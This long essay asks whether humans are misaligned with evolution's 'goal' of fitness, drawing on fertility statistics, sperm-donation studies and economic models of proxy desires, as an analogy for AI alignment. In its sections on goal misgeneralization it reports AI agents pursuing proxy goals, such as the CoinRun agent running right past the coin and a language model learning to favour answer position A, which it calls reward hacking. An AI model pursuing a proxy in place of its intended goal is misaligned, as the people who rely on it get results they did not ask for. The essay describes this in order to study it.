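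Vining and Cannell both judged people by reproduction but reached opposite conclusions. Cannell looked at the whole species and found that its population had grown greatly, while Vining compared individuals and found that those with the best opportunities to reproduce had the fewest children. Both were right about what they measured, but Vining's comparison is closer to the process that is supposed to have shaped us, because selection works through differences between individuals.

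The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in *A critique of Darwinian anthropology* (1989) and *Adaptiveness and adaptation* (1990) that counting children is the wrong way to study the human mind. Adaptiveness and adaptation are easy to confuse. A trait is adaptive if it increases its owner's reproduction now, and it is an adaptation if past selection shaped it to do some job. The number of children people have today is evidence of whether their traits are adaptive, but it may be no evidence of whether those traits are adaptations.

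An adaptation doesn't necessarily increase reproduction today, and a trait that does isn't necessarily an adaptation. The taste for sugar is plausibly an adaptation, and would remain one even if people with a sweet tooth now had fewer children than average. Forgetfulness probably increases the number of children people have today, because forgetful people miss their birth control pills, but that doesn't mean bad memory evolved because it led to more children.

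In a 1990 reply, Paul Turke defended measuring reproduction. He had done so himself on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll where 446 people lived by fishing and growing taro, much as their ancestors had. Turke and Betzig (1985) found that the islanders valued wealth and status and sought them whenever they could, and that the men who had them also had more children. This doesn't prove that selection shaped the desire for status, but it would have counted against that idea if high-status men had had fewer children than other men.

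Counting children is most informative in places like Ifaluk, where life has changed relatively little. Kaplan and Lancaster describe research on the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, whose births were on average 48 months apart. Nicholas Blurton Jones and colleagues calculated in 1989 that this spacing left the most surviving children, though others have criticised the analysis. In a similar calculation for the Ache of Paraguay, births were further apart than the best spacing. Results like these can at least show whether a supposed adaptation works under roughly the right conditions. In a modern city, a low count might mean that the mind was never built to promote reproduction, or that it was built to do so by means that no longer work.

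Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) favour the latter explanation in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*. Among hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food. A woman who ate well was more likely to ovulate and carry a pregnancy to term, so more wealth led to more children without her having to plan it. Money doesn't affect ovulation in this way. People still have the urge to invest in their own skills and their children's, and modern economies reward that investment almost without limit, so they study for longer, start families later and want fewer children. Some start so late that they have fewer children than they wanted.

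Most specialists now seem to accept that small modern families don't maximize fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016) reports that behavioural ecologists had largely assumed this, and suggests that this assumption is one reason they studied rich countries less than small-scale societies. But *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), a review of rival evolutionary explanations, says it is still unresolved whether low fertility is adaptive, and even what reproductive success means in the modern world.

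Symons's criticism doesn't refute Cannell, who says that only the score matters and isn't trying to work out what any part of the mind is for. But it does limit what anyone can infer from the score. If today's birth rates don't show what people evolved to want, then neither does today's population, and a large population is no evidence that selection gave people the right goals.

### Is the large population a side effect of power?

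TsviBT attributes the large human population to technology, and objects that Cannell credits people's goals with a result that almost any goals would have produced. TsviBT says we should find out what people want by looking at what they do once they no longer need power as a means to something else.

The size of a species' population can have little to do with its members' goals. A commenter on Cannell's post proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle beat humans on this measure. There are so many cattle because people like beef and milk, not because of anything cattle want.

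The human population grew largely because people learned to prevent disease, and fewer children died. Any species that wanted to stay alive would have had a reason to develop medicine, which supports TsviBT's argument. But people also used much of that medicine to save their children, and wanting one's children to live is very close to what selection favours, so the growth was partly a result of what people wanted.

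People's later behavior fits TsviBT's view better. As they grew richer and safer, they could have raised more children than any earlier generation, but they chose to have fewer. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the fertility rate in Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, fell to 0.87 in 2025. The government committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year. A rich country wouldn't need to pay people to have children if they were using their power mainly to have descendants.

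Cannell answers that reasons don't matter, quoting Yoda: "Do. Or do not. There is no try". In evolutionary terms, a man who dies young and a man who chooses to have no children have suffered failures of different organs. This is consistent, and anyone who adopts the outcome standard has to say something like it. But it means the standard can't distinguish a species that wants descendants from one that has them for other reasons. That difference may not matter today, but it could matter a great deal if the other reasons went away.

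### Does it matter if the success is temporary?

TsviBT predicts that humans will score very low on fitness once they have enough power to get what they want, which would make the present population a stage on the way to failure. People already say openly that they have goals other than spreading their genes, and some hope to leave DNA behind altogether.

Cannell calls this circular. He says that if the human case is meant to be evidence that misaligned optimizers cause disasters, nobody can support it by predicting that humans will cause one, because only what has already happened counts as evidence. He appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that starts with every computable hypothesis, gives the simpler ones more weight, and changes the weights only in response to observations, not its own forecasts.

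Cannell is right that a forecast can't be evidence for itself, but observations about the present can be evidence about the future. A commenter asked him to imagine examining a new AI and finding that it was plotting to kill its makers. The makers would still be alive, but they would have excellent evidence of a problem. Cannell agreed that seeing such a plan would count as an observation, and objected only to treating the predicted killing as one. TsviBT uses human intentions in the same way, since what people say and feel they want is a fact about them now.

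The evidence from birth rates also changes over time. When Cannell wrote in 2023, a commenter could still point out that world fertility was above replacement. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, that stopped being true in 2026. At Singapore's rate of 0.87 children per woman, each generation is about 41% as large as the one before. If the whole world had that rate and kept it for ten generations, or about 300 years, 8.3 billion people would become about 1.2 million, fewer than were alive when farming began.

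A lasting population decline probably won't happen, because selection would work against it. Cannell argues that if people's other motives too often failed to produce children, the genes of those who consciously set out to have descendants would become more common. Suppose that 95% of people have 1.5 surviving children per couple, the other 5% have four, and all children copy their parents. For every 100 people now, there would be about 81, 73 and 80 in the next three generations, with half of the third coming from the large families. The fourth would have 110, so the decline would be over in about a century.

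Real children don't copy their parents so closely. Another commenter argued that family size now depends more on culture than on genes, and that birth rates have fallen as countries develop, even in communities that resist the change. If most children of large families grow up to have small ones, the recovery could take far longer. A species with powerful technology may also change its way of life or its genome before selection has time to correct anything.

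Cannell can therefore say that humans have succeeded so far, and his critics can't refute him with a prediction. But the claim has to include "so far", because a population's size at one date shows only how well its members' motives have worked until then. Birth rates already suggest that the next few centuries may differ from the last few.

### Are we only seeing the survivors?

Our own survival is weak evidence of how often species as intelligent as humans survive, because only a species that has survived can ask the question. If a hundred species had become as intelligent as humans and ninety-nine had lost interest in having young and died out, the remaining one would still look back on a history of success.

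Cannell anticipated this objection. He argues that if intelligence often led to extinction, we should expect to find remains of earlier intelligent species, such as the ruined cities of elephant-like animals or traces of clever dinosaurs that stopped breeding. As far as he knows, there are none. A commenter offered two other explanations for this absence. Intelligent species may usually go wrong but be so rare that none came before us. Or they may usually leave biology behind, in which case the first species to do so is also the last.

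The rarity of intelligence alone makes the missing ruins very weak evidence about how often technological species die out. Suppose there was a 1% chance that any earlier species on Earth reached a human level of technology. If nine in ten such species die out, the chance of finding no ruins is 99.1%. If only one in ten dies out, the chance is 99.9%. Finding nothing is almost certain in either case, so it gives us almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

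Survivorship explains less about the size of the human population. People could have asked these questions in a world of 10 million as easily as in one of 8.3 billion, so the fact that they are here to ask doesn't explain the growth since farming began. Cannell can still cite that growth as evidence that human brains haven't been bad for human numbers. But the evidence comes from one species, so it doesn't show how often another species with the same abilities would have done as well.

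## Are humans misaligned if judged by what they want?

Many different sets of motives could have produced a population of 8.3 billion, so we can't tell what people want from the size of the population. Whether humans are misaligned by the motivation standard depends on what "wanting fitness" means. The phrase has three common meanings, and much of the argument about human misalignment comes from confusing them.

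Someone could want fitness itself, which means having the idea of spreading their genes and valuing that for its own sake. They could want the things that fitness largely consists of, such as children, nieces and nephews who survive to have children of their own. Or they could want proxies such as sex, sweet food and status, which aren't part of fitness.

Suppose a woman has two children, spends most of her money on them, looks after her sister's baby on Fridays, uses contraception, likes cake and hopes for a promotion. If alignment requires valuing the spread of her genes as such, she is clearly misaligned, because she has never thought about it. If it requires wanting children and relatives who thrive, she is partly aligned, because she wants some but would rather have the promotion and a quiet house than a fifth child. If wanting proxies is enough, she is almost completely aligned.

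A test that counts a species as aligned if it wants proxies for fitness is too easy to pass. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, mention moths, which seem to have a built-in desire to fly toward light. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies still has the desire that served its ancestors. Selection always works through some desire or response of this kind, so every animal would pass the test, whatever happened to it.

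Requiring people to want inclusive genetic fitness as such is too strict a test. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, so everyone born earlier would fail simply for lack of the idea. The serious disagreement is about whether wanting children and kin is close enough to wanting fitness.

### Do people pursue fitness or carry out adaptations?

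The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby gave the best-known reason to think that people don't pursue fitness as such. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argue that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Past selection built those programs, and the organism's present surroundings supply the inputs. If the result is good for the organism's fitness, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter.

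Their main example is incest avoidance. Inbreeding harms offspring, and for most of human history the children someone grew up with were usually siblings. People seem to have a mechanism that uses early closeness as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual interest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they had little sexual interest in one another, though they would have made suitable partners. They knew they weren't related, but this didn't change their feelings, as it would have if they had been choosing partners for the sake of their genes.

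Tooby and Cosmides say the belief that people pursue fitness comes from confusing how selection works with how the mind works. Both selection and some parts of the mind work by feedback. Selection makes designs that reproduce well more common, and these parts of the mind compare the world with a desired state and act to close the gap. This resemblance makes it tempting to treat the "goal" of selection as the organism's goal. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", a slogan that LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes and applies to taste. If taste worked to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

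A chess program only executes instructions, but it is also fair to say that it is trying to win, because executing those instructions is how it goes about winning. One might object that the slogan therefore sets up a false choice, since perhaps people go about spreading their genes by carrying out adaptations. But saying that the program is trying to win is useful because it lets us predict what the program will do in new positions, while saying that people are trying to spread their genes leads us to the wrong predictions about the kibbutzim and about cheeseburgers.

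Biologists often assume that animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2022) questions this assumption. Even if the assumption were right, it wouldn't show what actually motivates animals.

Tooby and Cosmides's argument counts heavily against the idea that people want fitness itself, but it doesn't show how much people want children. They accept that minds contain some goal-seeking parts, and a strong wish for children could be one of them.

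The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in their book *Unto Others* (1998), distinguish evolutionary altruism, which concerns effects, from psychological altruism, which concerns motives. Evolutionary altruism is usually defined as lowering one's own fitness to someone else's benefit (Reiss 1984). Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake. A worker honeybee is an evolutionary altruist even if she has no motives. A father who loves his daughter for her own sake is a psychological altruist, but feeding her raises his fitness, so he isn't an evolutionary altruist.

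A person can likewise achieve fitness without wanting it. A man who donates sperm purely out of kindness to infertile couples may have more biological children than any of his friends, without caring about spreading his genes at all.

### Why do so few men donate sperm?

Sperm donation is a good test of what men want because it offers descendants without sex, a partner or a child to bring up. The donor also avoids nearly all the work and expense of parenthood, since other people will feed, house and educate his offspring. A man who wanted to spread his genes would therefore have a very strong reason to donate.

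Few men donate sperm. *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022), from Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, reports about 400 new UK-based sperm donors a year since 2012. The country has roughly nine million men in their twenties and thirties, so at that rate about one in 1,100 would become a donor over twenty years.

Donating sperm can give a man many children. British clinics are allowed to use one man's donations for up to ten families. In the late 2010s, about 800 new donors a year, including foreign donors whose sperm was imported, accounted for about 2,800 births a year. That averages only 3.5 births per donor, but it is still more children than most British men have.

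There is no lack of demand either. By 2020, more than half of newly registered donors were from abroad, mostly from the United States and Denmark. Births from donated eggs, sperm or embryos rose from about 1 in 170 of all UK births in 2019 to 1 in 137 in 2024, according to HFEA's *Number of IVF patients triples in 30 years says fertility regulator*.

British law forbids paying donors more than reasonable expenses. The limit for sperm donors has been £45 a visit since October 2024, as BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* reports. If men generally wanted as many descendants as possible, they would compete to donate, and clinics could charge them instead of paying them.

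A reasonable reply is that most men couldn't donate sperm if they tried. Pacey, Lassen and colleagues (2026) report in *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* that only 3.79% of the 11,712 men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States became donors. A man might sensibly decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. Donors also have to make repeated visits, and British donors have to accept that their offspring can learn the donor's identity at 18.

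But the acceptance rate is low partly because of what men want. In the group that Pacey and colleagues compared with their egg donors, 61.19% of the men withdrew or stopped responding, while only 17.41% had a disqualifying health problem or failed a screening test. Among the men who didn't give up, about one in ten were accepted. If an accepted donor can expect 3.5 children, a man who sees his application through can expect about a third of a child on average. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different countries. For a man who wanted as many children as possible, a third of a child would be a lot to gain from some forms, blood tests and conversations with nurses.

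Most men don't donate sperm, which is strong evidence that they don't want fitness as such, but weaker evidence about whether they want children. A man may badly want a son he can take fishing and have no interest in a son he will never meet, because he wants to be a parent, which involves much more than having descendants.

#### What do donors want?

Even the men who do donate often have other reasons. *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors* found that many had been students who wanted easy money. One recalled that he could "pop in and deliver, go home, and collect", and then not think about it again. All the men also mentioned helping infertile people, and three said this was their main motive, having seen friends or relatives struggle to conceive.

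Men who donate through websites, where they deal with recipients directly, are more interested in reproduction than men who go through sperm banks. *Online sperm donation* asked several hundred online donors to rate their motives by importance. Helping others got a median rating of 5, and passing on their genes and having children each got 4. Payment came last, with about half saying it wasn't important at all. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating* found that 70 online donors gave more weight to procreation, and less to money, than 168 men from a sperm bank.

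The answers from online donors are good evidence that some people want to pass on their genes. But these donors are a tiny group who sought out an unusual way of doing it, so we can learn little from their answers about how common the desire is.

A few men have fathered dozens or even hundreds of children. In 2023 a Dutch court banned a man from donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children, CBS News reported. Dutch guidelines limit a donor to 25 children with 12 mothers. He had donated to several clinics, found other recipients through ads and online forums, and misled parents about how many children he already had. According to DW, the Netherlands had no central register that would have exposed him. The court threatened him with a fine of up to €100,000 for each further donation. *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram’s founder with 100* (Stadtmauer, 2026) describes other prolific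 donors. In Philadelphia, an infertility doctor secretly fathered dozens of children (Langfitt, 2026, *Infertility doctor secretly fathered dozens of children who created their own family*).

A man with 550 children has about 275 times as many as a man with two, but we can't infer from this that he wants what selection favours. A doctor might use his own sperm because it is convenient and his patients want to get pregnant. A man who breaks the rules to keep donating clearly wants something very much, but it could be gratitude or a feeling of importance. These cases do show how many children ordinary men could have had if they wanted them, and how few men took the opportunity.

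### Did the Sumerian want fitness?

In a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Steven Byrnes made the modest claim that a process which rewards X won't necessarily produce something that explicitly wants X. He thought everyone would agree, and gave egg and sperm donation as an example. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, he wrote, and many who have, and who know that donating would raise theirs, still don't donate.

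Cannell disagreed, arguing that people do explicitly want reproductive fitness, to varying degrees, and always have. An ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness in the only sense open to him. Cannell thought it would be pedantic to say otherwise because the man couldn't state a concept that biologists introduced in 1964. He also pointed to the command to "be fruitful and multiply" and to the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines.

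He is right that people can want a thing without having the scientific concept of it. A thirsty Sumerian wanted H2O, although he knew no chemistry. Water is H2O, so he couldn't get one without the other. The comparison works less well for children, because a person can get what he wants for them without increasing his fitness.

Suppose the Sumerian has two sons, and one announces that he will never marry. If the father valued his sons only as a means to descendants, he would have a reason to shift his land, money and attention to the other. Many fathers would be disappointed, and some might change their wills. But most would go on loving the unmarried son and wanting him to be happy, which suggests that they cared about him and not only about having grandchildren.

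The word "success" is also ambiguous. Parents usually want their children to be healthy, prosperous and respected, but the Uppsala study showed that this kind of success doesn't necessarily lead to more descendants. A parent there who cared above all about his children's success might well have chosen to have only two.

Wanting children is therefore also a proxy, though a much closer one than wanting sugar. Byrnes made roughly this point when he asked what follows if a system is trained on X and ends up wanting a closely related Y. He read Cannell as assuming that the system would then achieve plenty of X. Byrnes thought this might be true for some pairs but would fail spectacularly for others because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes hard for it. If so, the Sumerian's motives could be as good as anyone could reasonably have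 hoped for and still not be good enough.

Both men were partly right. The Sumerian was much better aligned than a moth, and Byrnes's critics can fairly object when someone describes human motives as unrelated to reproduction. Parents give up sleep, money and sometimes their lives for their children, which is what selection favoured. But most parents want a limited number of children, want those children to have good lives, and want many other things too. Humans are best described as partly aligned, with the largest gap in how many descendants they want.

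Byrnes and Cannell also agreed on more than their tone suggested. Byrnes granted that at least one person surely knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximize it. Cannell considered individual cases irrelevant in either direction because he judges only the species, so he abandons the motivation standard without showing that humans meet it.

### Would wanting fitness directly have been a bad design?

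Cannell argues that if selection had made humans consciously optimize for fitness and nothing else, the result "probably would have been a stupid failure of a design". Brains have limited resources and fitness is complicated, so a brain that had to work out how each meal and friendship would affect its genes would make many mistakes. It would do worse than a brain that simply enjoyed food and company.

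*Thou Art Godshatter* accepts much of this. An early human who set out to maximize inclusive fitness, without the detailed knowledge that biologists have only recently acquired, would have "fallen flat". The essay adds that brains learned from rewards such as the taste of fat long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to reason, it was easier to let them plan how to get the existing rewards than to replace all the rewards with a single goal. That replacement would have meant rebuilding the mind, and selection can only make small changes that bring an immediate benefit.

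Economists have worked out more exactly when proxies are useful.

#### Why pleasure can correct a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels imagine an agent that can take or refuse an option, such as a meal. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. To maximize its fitness, it should eat whenever *p* − *q* is above zero. But the agent doesn't know *p* or *q*, so it uses rough signals about each to form an estimate of the difference, δ.

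Let the agent value survival and reproduction at 1, and let *y* be the pleasure it takes in eating, whatever the consequences. It will eat when

*y* + δ > 0

If the agent's estimates are perfect, the best value of *y* is zero, because any pleasure in eating would sometimes lead it to eat when it shouldn't. An agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants.

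Now suppose the agent has never lived through a famine and always underestimates the value of eating by 0.10. A meal that would improve its chances by 0.04 seems to worsen them by 0.06, so an agent that took no pleasure in food would refuse it. Setting *y* to 0.10 cancels the error, and the agent chooses correctly every time without learning anything more about famine.

Real mistakes vary from one situation to the next, so no single *y* can correct them all. The best *y* makes the agent undecided about meals that are, on average, actually worth the same as going without. The strength of a desire therefore depends on the mistakes an animal makes in close decisions, not just on how useful the desired thing is. Rayo and Robson also make this point in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*.

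Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped the agent's tastes instead of just improving its beliefs because a taste is much easier to adjust than an understanding. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can favour whichever taste works out best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take an enormous number of coordinated changes. In their model, the agent therefore processes all its information with one general rule, even though some of its signals are more reliable than others.

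The model also implies that an agent needs no special desire for things whose benefits it understands. If it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't need to enjoy courtship to pursue it.

#### What one life can't teach

Trying things and seeing how many offspring survive would be a poor way for an animal to learn what to do, although it might seem simpler. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains that each individual has only a few offspring, which give very little evidence about which choice is better.

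Suppose that infants weaned on one food survive to adulthood 50% of the time, and infants weaned on another survive 52% of the time. A statistician wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there isn't one. The number of infants needed for each food is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

or about 19,600 infants in total. A mother who had eight children and weaned four on each food could expect the better one to save an extra 0.08 of a child. She would learn nothing from the result.

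Selection across a population can favor the better food even though she can't tell which it is. A population that weans 1,000 infants on each food in every generation passes 9,800 trials per food in ten generations. Nobody has to keep records, because if some people inherit a taste for the better food and feed it to their children, who inherit the taste too, those children survive 4% more often (52 is 4% more than 50). By the same arithmetic as for gene A, the taste would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 235 generations, or some 6,000 years. Chance could still wipe out the taste while it was rare, but the advantage is there in every generation.

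In this way, Robson says, an inherited taste gives one person the benefit of many other people's experience. He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue couldn't calculate to the end of most games, so it gave each piece and position a score that reflected how much it had contributed to winning in the past. A program that could calculate every game through to checkmate wouldn't need a score for a queen.

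#### Could a stronger drive have produced fewer people?

Cannell's argument about design can be extended to suggest that there might now be fewer humans if they had wanted children more. !Kung mothers who gave birth about every four years seem to have had the most surviving children, so a stronger urge to have babies could easily have reduced that number. People who spent all their spare time on mating and childcare might also never have developed the medicine that later let the population grow so large.

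The claim about birth spacing has some evidence behind it, but the claim about medicine is a guess. Both concern a crude urge to have babies rather than a desire for fitness. A woman who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible, and who understood the risks of close births, would space her births carefully and welcome vaccines. The argument is a good reason not to assume that a stronger desire for children always leads to more children, but it doesn't show that a well-informed desire for descendants would have backfired.

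### Does a good reason for proxies remove the misalignment?

The economic argument explains why selection would give people a taste for food and sex instead of a single wish for descendants. Someone could conclude that humans were never misaligned, since they have the motives that served fitness best.

Robson describes the situation in economists' terms, with a principal who wants a job done and an agent who does it. Nature is the principal, and it can choose the agent's tastes but can't be present when the agent makes decisions. Similarly, a firm may pay its salespeople a commission because it can't measure what each of them adds to long-term profit. That may be the best scheme available, and it may serve the firm very well. But a salesperson who pushes an unsuitable product on a loyal customer still wants the commission, not the profit. The firm's good reasons for offering the commission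 explain this mismatch but don't remove it.

The same is true of people, so the economic theory explains the misalignment without removing it. Under this theory, people's tastes needn't result from carelessness or bad luck, since even an ideal designer with the same limits would have given them tastes for things other than descendants.

The theory also makes Cannell's defence weaker today than it would have been 50,000 years ago. Proxies are useful because agents are ignorant, and people are now much less ignorant about reproduction. They know when conception is likely, which foods are harmful and how sperm banks work. Samuelson and Swinkels' reasoning implies that the better someone understands the world, the less they gain from wanting anything other than descendants. An educated adult who cared only about descendants might still misjudge many things, but would almost certainly recognise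 that sperm banks offer a way to have more of them.

Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why some inner conflict may be adaptive. They consider people who find cashews irresistible on the coffee table but are happy to leave them in the pantry. An ancestor could probably judge reliably whether a distant hunt was too dangerous, but less reliably whether he could safely skip the food in front of him, because famines were hard to foresee. It made sense for desire to override his judgement only when the food was close. A person who regrets eating the cashews has conflicting motives, so it isn't obvious which of them count as what that person wants.

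### How can anyone tell what people want?

Fitness can be estimated from births and deaths, but motives have to be inferred, usually from what people say, what they choose, and what they would choose if things were different. Each of these kinds of evidence can mislead.

People asked what they want may give the answer that sounds best. A donor who says he wants to help infertile couples may mean it, but he also knows that this sounds better than wanting money or hundreds of descendants. People may also be wrong about themselves. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses but paid off overall, while the other two gave larger gains but occasional disastrous losses. Healthy participants began to favour the good decks before they could say why, and their skin responses already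 showed a bias against the bad ones. If people can choose well without knowing their reasons, they might also want descendants without being aware of it. Cannell, who was about to have a child when he wrote his essay, said in a footnote that he couldn't yet fully articulate his reasons.

People could be said to want fitness unconsciously, but only if that desire affected what they do. A man who unconsciously wanted as many descendants as possible would be drawn to donating sperm, and most men are not.

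Choices are harder to fake than survey answers. *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?* reports that 39% of the men in an Austrian survey said they were willing to donate sperm, whereas only about one man in 1,100 becomes a donor in Britain. The countries differ, and willing men may never apply or may fail the screening, but the gap is enormous. However, many motives can lead to the same choice. A Danish student who donated for beer money and a man who wanted a hundred children would look identical in a clinic's records. Not donating is ambiguous too, since some men have never thought of it.

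One can separate motives that lead to the same choice by changing the circumstances and seeing who changes their mind. Suppose a sperm bank told its donors that it would now use their sperm only for research, for the same pay. A student who donated for the money would keep coming, and a man who wanted a hundred children would leave. The kibbutzim were an accidental experiment of this kind. They separated growing up together from being related, which almost always coincide elsewhere, and people's feelings toward each other depended on whether they had grown up together.

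Such experiments are rare, so most arguments about human motives rely on imagined ones, including the offers that Soares puts to his readers. Imagined choices have no consequences, and people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. They may also have no settled preference until someone asks. If a man has never wondered whether he cares about his genes or only about his children, his answer may depend on which he is asked about first.

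## Are humans misaligned if judged by how they act in conditions they did not evolve in?

The off-distribution standard tests whether people who remain healthy and capable still act in ways that serve their fitness under conditions they did not evolve in. Contraception, sperm banks and cheap sugar created such conditions quickly, and we can see how people responded.

### The coin at the end of the level

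The best-known test of this kind used a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

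Getting the coin and going right earned the same points in the training levels, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to favour that position rather than the correct answer, even though every training example was correct.

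The score alone can mislead us about what an agent is pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. This isn't necessarily a partial success, because an agent that runs right will bump into many coins by accident. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Birth rates need the same caution, because a species that wanted only sex and had unreliable contraception would still have many babies.

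Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal their agent had learned, reaching the wall or simply moving right. They built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different proxies, so no single goal explained both, even in this simple agent.

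### Why does competence have to survive?

A failure is evidence about an organism's goals only if the organism could have succeeded by acting differently. If a pollutant made half the population infertile, births would fall sharply, but we would learn nothing about what people were trying to do. Likewise, a CoinRun agent that falls into lava shows a lack of skill, whatever its goal.

Langosco and colleagues make this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. It may be heading for some goal, or it may be following a fixed routine with no goal, as a simple device does. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

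*p*(path) = Σ *p*(path | *R*) × η(*R*)

The sum runs over all possible goals *R*, and η(*R*) is how plausible each seemed beforehand. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent scores badly on the intended goal, but its path is more probable if it has some goal than if it is a device. In a small grid world, one program kept going to the square where its target had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another program got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability of pursuing a goal was only about 0.07.

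People who use contraception easily meet this condition. A woman who remembers a pill every day, and stops when she wants a baby, is healthy, understands how conception works and is clearly acting on a goal. The case for misalignment is stronger here than in CoinRun, where the experimenters moved the coin, because people invented contraception themselves, largely to have sex without pregnancy.

### What did contraception break?

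For most of human history, a man with more sexual partners would usually have had more children. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tested how much of this connection remained among French-speaking men in Quebec. He asked whether high-status men had more children, and whether they would have had more if nobody had used contraception.

To answer the second question, he estimated each man's potential conceptions from his sex life. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula:

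potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*Pᵢ*]

Here *p* is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, *Pᵢ* is the number of acts with partner *i*, and the sum runs over all the man's partners in a given period. With *p* at about 3%, a man who has sex 50 times with one partner scores 0.78. Having sex 200 times with the same partner raises the score only to 0.998, because she can't conceive again while she is pregnant. Having sex 50 times with each of four partners gives 3.13. The measure therefore depends much more on the number of partners than on how often a man has sex.

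Status did not correlate with the men's actual number of children (*r* = .00), but it did correlate with potential conceptions, at .16 for the whole sample and .63 for unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

The evidence is weaker than his abstract suggests. According to the abstract, status accounted for as much as 62% of the variance in potential fertility, but the correlation across all the men was .16, which corresponds to less than 3%. He called his sample representative, but Kanazawa points out that it consisted of acquaintances of students at two universities, and that some analyses used groups as small as 8 or 14 of its 433 members.

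Kanazawa repeated the test with a large national survey of Americans. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes had had more sexual partners since age 18 and had sex more often, after he accounted for age, race, marital status and religion. The differences were small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher was associated with less than a tenth of a standard deviation more partners over five years. Men with higher incomes had, if anything, very slightly fewer children.

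Both researchers assume that men would have had the same sex lives without contraception, which is doubtful. A woman on the pill may agree to a brief affair that she would refuse if she risked getting pregnant. The estimates of potential conceptions are therefore probably too high, especially for men with many casual partners.

Kanazawa explains the results by saying that men's brains have difficulty telling sex that can lead to conception from sex that can't. This may be true of desire, since a man doesn't stop finding his wife attractive when she starts taking the pill. But it can't be the whole explanation, because couples use contraception knowing the difference, and for most of their lives they prefer sex that doesn't produce babies.

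The connection between status and number of children hasn't disappeared everywhere. Liu and Lummaa (2013) studied Finland during its transition from large families to small ones. The gap in lifetime fertility between high- and low-status men shrank, but the strength of selection on status did not, because selection depends on relative numbers. For example, if high-status men went from having 6 children to 2.4, and other men went from 5 to 2, the gap would shrink from 1 child to 0.4, but high-status men would still have 20% more children.

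People still seek status and sex, and status still seems to bring men somewhat more sex. But sex now leads to conception less reliably, so these motives no longer produce children unless people also decide to have them.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. People in rich countries similarly go on accumulating education and savings long after they have enough to raise another child.

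### Are people just following old drives in new ways?

Sotala thinks that contraception changed less than this account implies. Sex alone was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn needs years of care. Parents also had to want the child to live, and some hunter-gatherers limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. He says foragers tend to have small families and farmers large ones, because children are a burden to foragers and an asset to farmers. He thinks people have always weighed children against other things and still do. He cites a survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them, while the other 78% had children or wanted them.

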